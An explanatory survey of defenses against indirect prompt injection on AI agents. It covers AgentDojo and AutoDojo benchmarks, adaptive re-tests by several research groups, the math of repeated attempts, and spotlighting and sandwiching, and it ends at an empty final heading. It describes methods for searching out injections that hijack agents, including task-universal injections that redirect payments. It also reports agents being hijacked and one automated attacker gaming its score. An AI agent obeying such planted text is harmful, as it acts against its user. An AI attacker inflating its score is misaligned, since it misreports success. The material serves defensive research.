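# Which defenses against prompt-injection hijacking of AI agents hold up under re-testing

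## How an agent is hijacked and where defenses intervene

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools. It can search an inbox, open a file, send a payment or run a command. Much of the text it reads comes from people other than its user. Anyone can send an email or post a hotel review containing text meant to change what the agent does. Security researchers call such text an indirect prompt injection. The agent is hijacked when the injection makes it take an action the attacker chose.

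The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual worry was a user typing hostile instructions into a chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that a stranger could also inject instructions by placing text where an application would later retrieve it. Text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the text was invisible to the person viewing the page. The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once.

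### The agent loop

Most agents run on a simple loop, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes. The model starts with the user's request and a system message that describes its role and lists its tools. It writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a structured request to run one tool with given arguments, such as a payee and an amount. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model uses this longer conversation to produce the next call, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer.

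*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a test task in which a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The agent calls a file-reading tool with the file's name and gets back the text of the bill, including the account to pay and the amount. It then calls the payment tool with that account and amount, receives a confirmation and reports back to the user.

When a user asks an agent to pay a bill saved in a file, the agent has to get the account number and the amount from the file. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much the user specifies, and calls a request "param-open" when the user names the action but leaves its details to the content. An agent that ignored the file would be safe from anything planted in it, but it could not pay the bill.

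A model can follow planted text instead of the user's request because it receives both in the same form. Before each step, software joins the system message, the request, the earlier tool calls and their results into one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Markers show where the user's words end and a tool result begins, but Hofer and colleagues point out that nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* treats hijacking as the latest case of an old computer security problem and traces it to this lack of separation.

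In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which separate the command from the visitor's text so that the database cannot interpret that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises developers to limit the damage a hijacked model can do.

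Models receive markers that distinguish user text from tool results, but writing style can outweigh them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained simple classifiers to recognize, from a model's internal activity, which marker a passage carried. When text written in the style of a user was marked as a tool result, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it can't directly measure closed commercial models, but the results do explain why labeling text as data might fail to make a model treat it that way.

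### Why this is not a jailbreak

The user is the victim of an indirect injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker, trying to get content that the model's developer has prohibited. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post distinguishing the two because people often confuse them.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little in the bill example, because a bank transfer is an ordinary request. A particular transfer is harmful because the user didn't ask for it. Unlike in a jailbreak, the defender can trust the user, so a defense can compare the agent's actions with the original request, or stop and ask the user.

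This also means that no one can identify an injection from its wording alone. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing an instruction to send a finished report to some address. That line is only material to summarize if the user asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions.

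### Two attacks on the bill

Suppose the file holds a genuine bill, and an attacker has added text to it. The text could be an instruction to make an added transfer, meaning a further payment to the attacker's account. The agent may still pay the real bill, in which case the user gets the expected confirmation and has little reason to look further.

The planted text can instead change the payee, by giving the agent some reason to send the requested payment to a different account. The agent makes one payment, with the expected tool and for the right amount, but the money goes to the attacker. Chang and colleagues make the same distinction between attacks that change which actions an agent takes and attacks that change only the contents of those actions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "task tampering" for attacks that corrupt the task in progress.

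The user told the agent to take the details from the file, so it may be unclear why a changed payee in that file counts as an attack. Zhang and colleagues define an injection as content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. If a fraudster wrote the entire bill and the user asked the agent to pay whatever it listed, the false account would count as misinformation, and a human clerk might well fall for it too. The running example therefore assumes that the user means the account on the genuine bill and that the stranger has no authority to change it. Testers need to settle this in advance. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) points out that adding a hostile note can leave a payment task unchanged, whereas replacing the payee turns it into a different task.

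### Where defenses act on the loop

Defenses differ in which part of the loop they change.

| Place in the loop | What the defense does | On the bill |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Marks tool results as data, or repeats the user's request after them | The bill's text reaches the model between markers, with a reminder of the task |
| The model's training | Teaches the model to give outside text less authority | The model should use the bill's details and ignore any orders in it |
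| Incoming content | Flags or removes suspected injections | The planted text disappears, or the run stops, before the model reads the bill |
| The tools | Restricts which calls the agent may make | The rules allow a payment, because the user asked for one, and may limit its number or size |
| Planning and reading | Fixes the steps before any outside text arrives | The plan is to read the file and pay once; the account and amount still come from the file |
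| The user's approval | Pauses before an action with consequences | The user sees the payee and the amount, and accepts or declines |

Changes to the prompt or the training make the model less likely to follow planted text, but whether it does still depends on the model. A filter on incoming content has to recognize the injection. Limits on tools and a fixed plan don't, because ordinary code outside the model can block a second payment whatever the planted text contains. The rules that such code enforces are called a policy. David C favors such safeguards. Their weakness, as Ma and colleagues note, is that they need a clear specification of what the agent should do.

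That specification is easy to write for the added transfer, since the user asked for one payment. It is harder to write for the changed payee, because a plan that permits one payment also permits one payment to the wrong account. The defense therefore has to check the arguments as well as the tool. It might record where each value came from (its provenance), but the genuine and false accounts are both in the same file, so a record that names only the file doesn't distinguish them. The user can catch the false account when asked to approve the payment, but only if they know the right one or look it up.

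### Attack success rate and clean utility

Two numbers summarize most tests. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. Clean utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Suppose a tester pairs each of 20 user tasks with 5 attacker goals, which gives 100 attacked runs. The figures below are invented.

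| Agent | Hijacked runs | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attack | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30 of 100 | 30% | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| With a filter | 5 of 100 | 5% | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| With every tool call blocked | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The agent in the last row has an attack success rate of zero because it never does anything. It makes no transfer to the attacker, but it doesn't pay the bill either. The filter, a more realistic case, prevents 25 of the 30 hijackings but also loses four tasks that the undefended agent would have finished. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common attacks are, since the filter can stop the agent from finishing tasks even when nobody is attacking.

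A weak agent can look secure for a similar reason. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that less capable ones often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. They also report utility under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. A defense that aborts the run whenever it detects something suspicious scores poorly on this measure, because the attacker gets no money but can still stop the bill from being paid.

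An average attack success rate also combines very different harms. CAISI tested five attacker tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to running a malicious program, and measured an average success rate of 57%. When its staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, because a model's output varies from run to run. A single-attempt rate can therefore understate the risk when an attacker can easily retry.

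### AgentDojo

Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each setting has working tools and made-up data, with marked places where a tester can insert an injection.

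AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker task in the same setting. The first release had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks across four settings, which made 629 pairs. The bank, for example, has 16 user tasks, including the bill, and 9 attacker tasks, which makes 144 pairs. Later versions have more than 900 pairs in total, according to Hofer and colleagues. Much of the growth is in the workspace. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version in a UK government collection of AI tests, lists 14 attacker tasks there, compared with 6 in the original. The workspace also has the most user tasks, so it now accounts for more than half of all pairs and strongly affects any overall average.

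Ordinary code scores each run. For each user task, a function inspects the agent's answer and compares the state of the simulated setting before and after the run. A separate function checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether money reached the attacker's account. Other test environments have used a language model as the judge, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

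Even with exact scoring, results can differ between versions of the same benchmark. For OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, Inspect Evals lists an attack success rate of 47.7% from the original leaderboard and 31.4% from its own version, with the same type of attack and almost identical clean utility. This gap of 16 points, with no change of defense, is a reason to distrust small differences between papers that used different versions.

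AgentDojo's attacks also resemble the added transfer in the bill example more than the changed payee. The attacker tasks for the bank that Inspect Evals gives as examples each call for an extra transaction, and Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks in general mostly redirect the agent to a task of the attacker's own. A low score is therefore better evidence that a defense stops an added transfer than that it stops a changed payee. The attacks supplied with AgentDojo are also static, meaning they were written without regard to the defense under test. Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that it is easy to build a defense that stops any given attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add adaptive attacks, which are revised against the particular defense.

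## How researchers re-test a defense

In a static test, researchers run a published set of injections against an agent with and without the defense and compare the two attack success rates. These tests are easy to run, and anyone can repeat them. But the people who build defenses can read the published set too. A filter may learn the phrases that recur in it, and its score then measures only how well it recognizes those phrases, while attackers can use different ones.

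Researchers usually re-test a published defense by replacing the original paper's static test with an adaptive one. In an adaptive test, they revise their injections after seeing the result of each attempt, and report how often the revised versions succeed.

### Static and adaptive results side by side

In its hijacking evaluation of January 2025, CAISI ran both kinds of test on one model, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. That model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's own attacks. CAISI's staff and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for it. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and measured them on the remaining tasks, so no attack was scored on the tasks used to develop it. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one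 81%. The new attacks also worked in the bank, travel and Slack settings, though they weren't tuned for those.

No separate defense was running in that test, so the 11% describes the model alone. The two are often confused, because a defense can score well on a static test only because the model underneath it already resists the attack. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defense, so almost anything added to that model would appear to work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) reports that the standard attack never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the paper's adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

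Image-recognition researchers met the same problem years earlier. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many published defenses against this failed once attackers adapted to them. Ma and colleagues recall a 2020 study that broke thirteen such defenses, even though their authors had tested them adaptively. So an author's own adaptive test, though better evidence than a static one, doesn't replace a test by someone who wants the defense to fail.

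Some papers fall in between. They test the defense with a general-purpose attack algorithm from earlier work, without adjusting it. Nasr and colleagues don't count this as adaptive, because nobody has examined how the defense works and where it might fail.

### What the attacker can see

Adaptive tests differ in how much the attacker learns from each attempt. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker has white-box access to both the agent and its defense. In the most restrictive tests, the attacker learns only how many times an injection worked.

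| Access | What the attacker sees | Where testers used it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's internals, including how a small change to the input would shift the output | Zhan and colleagues |
| Black-box with probabilities | The output, and how probable the model made each word | Nasr and colleagues, in their reinforcement learning attacks |
| Black-box with output only | The agent's text and its tool calls | Hofer and colleagues, in their search attack |
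| Success counts only | How many runs ended in the attacker's action | Ma and colleagues |

The last row most closely matches the situation of someone who plants text in a stranger's bill. This attacker can't see the agent's reasoning or tell how often the attack failed, but can count the payments that arrive.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the user. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact request and the files involved from one who must write a single injection that works across many requests, which they call a task-universal attack. Someone who puts an injection in a hotel review for any agent to read has to attack this second way.

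Re-tests also differ in how much the attacker knows about the defense. Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how a system works, because a design that depends on secrecy fails as soon as someone describes it. Nasr and colleagues make this assumption for their automated attacks. The attacker in AutoDojo knows only the general kinds of defense that exist and has to guess which one is running.

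Giving an attacker more information can weaken the attack. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacking model the reason each injection had failed and the filter's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model had concentrated on getting past the filter, and the injections that got through were worse at steering the agent. A white-box result is therefore not always an upper limit on what a less informed attacker can do.

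### Four ways of searching for an attack

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a single loop. The tester starts with candidate injections, scores them against the defended system, and uses the best ones to guide the next round of candidates. The candidates can come from gradients, reinforcement learning, search or people.

A gradient measures how a small change in a model's input would move its output toward a chosen target. Computing one requires white-box access. The method works well on images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but text is made of separate tokens, so a program has to swap whole tokens with the gradient as a rough guide, and it often ends up with gibberish. Hofer and colleagues tested how much the gradient helped by replacing it with random choices. On the small model they used, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the guided version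 about 25%.

Ma and colleagues describe the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* as white-box, which is misleading for agents. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of the twelve defenses they tested, a jailbreak defense, and all their AgentDojo results came from search-based attacks or human attackers.

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacking model ran 32 sessions for every case, with five tries per session, and saw the response and a score after each try. Training then made high-scoring behavior more likely. Against one detector, scores stayed low until the attacker found a few partial successes to refine and then jumped, so a tester who stopped before the jump would have called that detector robust.

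In a search attack, a language model rewrites earlier candidate prompts, a second model rates the results from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a varied collection of the best. The attacking model's weights don't change. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per scenario, but most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200.

People do the same thing by hand, and they can bring in ideas from outside the loop. Tests that rely on people are harder to repeat, which is one reason Ma and colleagues wanted an automatic benchmark.

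All the automated methods search for attacks that raise a score, but the score can rise without the attack succeeding. One of the trained attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. This exploited a general tendency of language models, so the higher score was not evidence about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every reported attack by hand. Hofer and colleagues used a language model to guide their search, and on their small target only 52.3% of the attacks it judged successful had actually succeeded. They took their final figures from AgentDojo's own scoring code.

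### Three re-tests

Three papers re-tested many defenses at once.

| | Zhan and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues | Ma and colleagues (AutoDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 | 2026 |
| Defenses | 8 | 12, of which 2 target jailbreaks | 10 |
| Agent cases | 100 | 80, for eight of the defenses | 389 from AgentDojo, plus a second benchmark |
| Models behind the agents | Two small open models | Four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | Five, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
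| Attack method | Gradients | Chosen separately for each defense | Search with success counts |
| Clean utility | Not measured | Measured on AgentDojo | Measured |

Zhan and colleagues tested three detectors, four changes to the model's input and one kind of extra training. Their cases came from InjecAgent, an older benchmark, and were split evenly between directly harmful actions and data theft. Each InjecAgent case covers only part of a task. It starts as if the agent had already called the right tool, gives the agent a tool result containing an injection, and checks the agent's next one or two outputs. The researchers optimized a separate attack string for each case, and when the defense was a detector, they optimized the string to fool the detector as well.

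Attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense they tried. The original attacks had succeeded against the undefended agents 56% of the time on one model and 9% on the other. The 9% came from a weaker attack, so the higher rates don't show that the defenses made the second agent easier to hijack. To learn how much protection a defense adds, a tester has to run the same adaptive attack with the defense switched off. Nasr and colleagues did this on AgentDojo, and for most combinations of model and defense, the success rates with and without the defense were close.

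Nasr and colleagues tested each defense on the benchmark used in its original paper, sometimes adding others, and chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the twelve defenses, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. This design tests whether a defense can be broken, but Nasr and colleagues note that it can't rank the defenses, because they faced different attacks on different tasks.

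Eight of the twelve defenses were tested in AgentDojo, on cases from its Slack, travel and workspace settings. Of the other four, two were jailbreak defenses and two faced injections in text-only tasks where the model had no tools to call. Nasr and colleagues left out AgentDojo's banking setting because they considered it less realistic for present-day agents.

None of the twelve defenses limits which tools an agent may call, separates the planner from the content the agent reads, or asks the user to confirm actions. The testers left out designs that fix the plan in advance because, in most of their scenarios, the planted text would arrive too late to change the plan, so the attack would be certain to fail. They don't conclude from this that such designs are secure. These designs suit fewer kinds of task, and a fair test would use tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it has just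 read.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that defenses enforced by code outside the model have mostly faced static tests, the same method that made the twelve defenses look strong. They expect attacks on these defenses to work differently. If a rule forbids a payment, getting past a detector doesn't help, so the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow.

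#### The contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, each built from one AgentDojo user task and one attacker task. Contestants typed the text they wanted to plant, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and tried again. They didn't know which model they faced or whether a defense was on. Shorter successful injections scored higher, which gave contestants a reason to continue after their first success. AgentDojo's automatic scoring was sometimes wrong, so human judges heard appeals.

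Contestants beat every challenge, although in many of them fewer than one submission in ten succeeded. A challenge counted as beaten if anyone succeeded, while the rate per submission includes attempts by experts, beginners and people who sent the same text repeatedly.

The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. Contestants as a group succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69% of them. An automated search can therefore miss attacks that exist, as this one did in nearly a third of the scenarios. The gap doesn't prove that humans are far better attackers, because it compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program whose results vary a lot from run to run. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

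#### AutoDojo

Ma and colleagues designed AutoDojo for a much more limited attacker. It starts from published injections, and in each of six rounds a language model uses the scores so far to write one new candidate. The attacker sees only how many user tasks the candidate hijacked. The same injection has to work for every user request that leads the agent to a given document, because an attacker who edits a document can't know what users will ask about it.

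Four of the ten defenses in AutoDojo limit what the agent may do, including one that separates planning from reading, so AutoDojo tests a kind of defense that Nasr and colleagues left out. It includes the bank but drops the workspace. In a trial run of the workspace, the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of the cases.

Two details of AutoDojo's design lower its success rates. The final injection must differ from all the published ones it started from, so against weak defenses AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the static attack. For two of the defenses that use a second language model, AutoDojo developed its injections against a cheaper substitute for that model and then used them against the real one. Ma and colleagues describe the success rates against those two defenses as lower bounds.

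Even so, attack success rates rose well above their levels in static tests for many of the defenses that had looked strong, though not for all ten. The increases were smaller than in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### When an attack fails

A successful attack shows that a defense can fail, but when an attack fails, either the defense is strong or the attack was weak. Hofer and colleagues measured how much the choice of attack matters by testing attacks with no defenses in place. They used 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, ran each attack's optimization four times, and tried every resulting injection six times.

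On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a black-box search produced task-universal injections that succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for a gradient method with full access to the model. If researchers had been testing a defense and had tried only the gradient method, readers might have credited the defense with the lower success rate. The gradient method also took more computing time, about 22 hours per run compared with 2.4 for the black-box search.

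The language model that writes the injections mattered even more. When Hofer and colleagues changed only the attacking model, from GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the 45.2% fell to 10.7%. One problem is that an attacking model's own safety training interferes with the task. In an early version of the set-up, almost half of GPT-5-mini's unsuccessful searches ended with an empty injection or a refusal to write one. A test that doesn't check for these cases can wrongly count them as successes for the defense.

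With GPT-5 as the target, the best attack succeeded only about 5% of the time. This probably reflects real robustness, since the same attack did much better on the small model, but the 5% rate applies only to that attack. Over the four runs, an attack succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. Using GPT-5-mini as the attacker would have produced a rate of 0.4%.

Reusing attacks developed on another model can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Hofer and colleagues developed gradient attacks on Qwen3-4B that succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI analyzed the public contest against 13 models and found that attacks developed on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A tester who develops attacks on a small open model and uses them on a leading commercial one will therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

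The attack's budget has a similar effect. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of runs as AutoDojo, and the best of them hijacked an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent in 23.1% of cases, compared with 52.4% for AutoDojo. The two attacks that use reinforcement learning did better against nearly every defense when they were trained for the longer period their inventors intended. A low rate is informative only if researchers also report which attack produced it, which model wrote the injections and how many tries the attack had.

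### Repeated attempts

The number of tries matters even when the attacker learns nothing from them. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred.

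The security company Gray Swan measured the 4.7% for a single attempt on Anthropic's 2025 model, along with 33.6% for ten attempts and 63.0% for a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Willison describes the chart in Anthropic's announcement, which also has figures for competing models. The formula's predictions are shown here next to Gray Swan's measurements.

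| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts: predicted | Ten attempts: reported | A hundred attempts: predicted | A hundred attempts: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | over 99% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | over 99% | 92.0% |

The formula predicts too high a success rate every time, probably mainly because 4.7% is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Once an easy scenario has been broken, further attempts on it add nothing, and a hard one may survive them all. As an invented example, if 37% of scenarios were impossible to break and each attempt on the others succeeded 7.5% of the time, the rates would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. These rates are close to the reported ones, so although the real spread of difficulty is surely less tidy, it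 could be enough to explain the gap.

The attempts weren't fully independent either. Anthropic explains in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document that reports the model's test results) that Gray Swan chose attacks that people had written in an earlier contest and that had worked on several models. A model that resists one of these attacks may well resist others like it.

The hundred attempts came from a fixed set that nobody revised against Claude Opus 4.5, so they were not adaptive. The card charts the benchmark twice, once for indirect injections alone and once with direct injections and jailbreaks added. The 4.7% may come from the second chart, so it isn't safe to quote as a rate for indirect injections.

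Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly attribute the same three figures to an adaptive attack on coding agents, which Anthropic lists as a separate test. In that test, 0.7% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking, and 17.5% of attackers succeeded when they had 200 attempts to refine their attack. The formula would give 75% for 200 attempts. An attacker who learns from failure should in principle succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p rises over the attempts, but here the differences between scenarios evidently lowered the success rate by more than learning raised it.

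CAISI measured a rise from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, which fits the same explanation, since the formula would give near-certain success. The average would be 80% if, for example, four of the five attacker tasks always succeeded eventually and the fifth never did. In a later case reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

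Some of these percentages come from very few scenarios. The rates after 200 attempts in Anthropic's computer-use tests are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios. A different outcome in one scenario would then change a result by about seven percentage points. That may be why the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to do slightly worse with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%).

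The formula is still a useful warning that even if each attempt has a small chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with repeated attempts. To estimate that chance, testers have to repeat the attempts and count the scenarios in which at least one succeeds.

### Is the unlimited attacker realistic?

One objection to these re-tests is that few real attackers have such favorable conditions. Nasr and colleagues say they gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. Their contestants could also see an agent's reasoning, which someone sending a malicious email cannot do. Repeated failed attempts may also attract attention in a real attack.

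Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* offers some evidence for this view. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed, though the volume of messages did some accidental harm by leading Google to suspend the account. But the challenge tested only one agent with one secret, and the agent's instructions expressly forbade revealing credentials because of anything in an email. An assistant that is supposed to pay the bills it receives can't have such a simple rule about payments.

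Nasr and colleagues answer that a defense which falls to a day of rented computing offers no security in the cryptographic sense. That is right, but a defense can fail this standard and still be useful, as most locks are. The low-budget tests are a more persuasive reply because they often succeeded quickly. Against one filter protecting a GPT-4o-mini agent, the static attack never succeeded, but Ma and colleagues reached a success rate of 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. In the scenarios where the searches by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense.

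Those budgets are larger than they sound, because AutoDojo scores each candidate on every user task that reads the planted text. Six rounds in the bank setting, which has 16 user tasks, could mean close to a hundred runs of the agent. The same filter held up far better on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where AutoDojo reached only 4.6%, so a small budget that is enough to attack a weak model may not be enough for other models.

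Still, an attacker who can buy the same product can make those runs on their own copy instead of the victim's account. The attacks that CAISI developed in one setting also worked in three others. An attacker can also send the finished text to many people at once. At a success rate of 4.7%, sending one message to a thousand users would hijack about 47 agents on the first attempt.

The complaint is therefore reasonable when a defense fails only after hundreds of well-informed queries, because such a defense may be adequate where little is at stake or a person reviews the outcome. It is much weaker when a defense fails within six rounds against an attacker who can see only how many attempts succeeded.

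## Prompt hardening, delimiters and repeated instructions

The easiest defenses to deploy change only the text that the model receives, so they need no new training or second model. A developer adds a few sentences to the system prompt or edits each tool result before it enters the conversation.

### The main variants

A system-prompt warning tells the agent once, at the start, not to follow any instructions it finds in files and web pages. A reminder puts a similar sentence next to the untrusted text. *Robustness via Referencing* (2025) describes a reminder placed right after the user's request, while AutoDojo puts one before every tool result.

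Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. In the bill example, the request to pay the bill appears again after the file's contents, so the planted text is no longer the last thing the agent reads before choosing its next step.

Spotlighting marks the untrusted text itself. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms, each with a system prompt that explains the marking. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so a sentence planted in the middle of the text is marked too. Encoding converts the whole text to a format such as base64, which represents it as a string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode as it reads.

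Under any of these measures, the agent is supposed to use the bill's details and ignore any orders in the file. This rule clearly applies to the added transfer, which is an order. It helps less with the changed payee, because an account number is one of the details the agent is supposed to use. Repeating "pay the bill" doesn't help with the changed payee either, since a payment to the wrong account also seems to satisfy that request.

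### The original results

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft generated 1,000 documents containing variations of one simple attack, an instruction to forget the task and answer with a single keyword. They had three OpenAI models summarize the documents or answer questions about them. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the injected instruction more than half the time, and a warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking lowered it to 3.1% for summaries and 8.0% for questions, and encoding lowered it to 0.0% and 1.8%. On that model, encoding therefore fits the paper's headline result, a fall from above 50% to below 2%, better than datamarking does.

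Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse because it made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 still did well on most of the tests. For an agent that pays bills, one wrong digit in a decoded account number would matter much more than a slightly worse summary.

None of these models had tools, and an attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole answer. If a response summarized the document and also mentioned the keyword, the attack counted as a failure. In AgentDojo, by contrast, an agent that paid the real bill and then made the attacker's added transfer would count as hijacked. Hines and colleagues say they saw the same trends with a looser definition of success.

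The researchers also tried adding worked examples of ignored injections to the prompt, which lowered attack success on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 5%. They distrusted this result because the people who write the examples and the test know the same attacks.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested delimiters and sandwiching on a GPT-4o agent against AgentDojo's static attack. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that, in their published runs for 76 of the user tasks, attacks succeeded 40.2% of the time with delimiters and 25.4% with sandwiching. On the full benchmark, attacks on the undefended model succeeded 47.7% of the time, so delimiters did little even against an attack that nobody had adapted to them.

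Sandwiching also raised clean utility from 67.1% to 82.9%, or 12 more of the 76 tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that such defenses put more emphasis on the user's original instructions, which would help an agent that tends to lose track of long tasks. They called sandwiching a reasonable defense against their own attack but thought it unlikely to withstand adaptive attacks.

### Under adaptive attack

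That prediction held up when Nasr and colleagues re-tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo. They reported success rates as low as 1% for the static attack and above 95% for their adaptive search against both defenses. Those numbers summarize results that differ considerably across four models. Each cell below gives the static rate, then the adaptive rate.

| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
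|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

The 1% comes from Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. That low rate is mostly due to the training, since the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time on the same model with no added defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, neither defense stopped even the static attack.

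GPT-5 Mini is the exception to the 95% figure. Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on it from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 of the 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to close the gap, and results from a single search vary a lot, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss.

On the other three models, the defenses barely slowed the search for a working injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defense and 14 with either spotlighting or sandwiching. On Meta SecAlign, it was 37 with or without either defense.

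In the public contest, people produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. These totals depend on how many people tried, so a more useful comparison is between paired challenges, which set the same task with and without the defense. With spotlighting, the share of successful submissions rose on four of six model configurations and fell on two. It rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. The results for sandwiching were similarly mixed. Each defense had only one pair of tasks, and different people may have attempted the two versions, so this is weak evidence that spotlighting makes agents easier to hijack. The results do suggest that any protection was too small to detect in this comparison.

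#### AutoDojo's results

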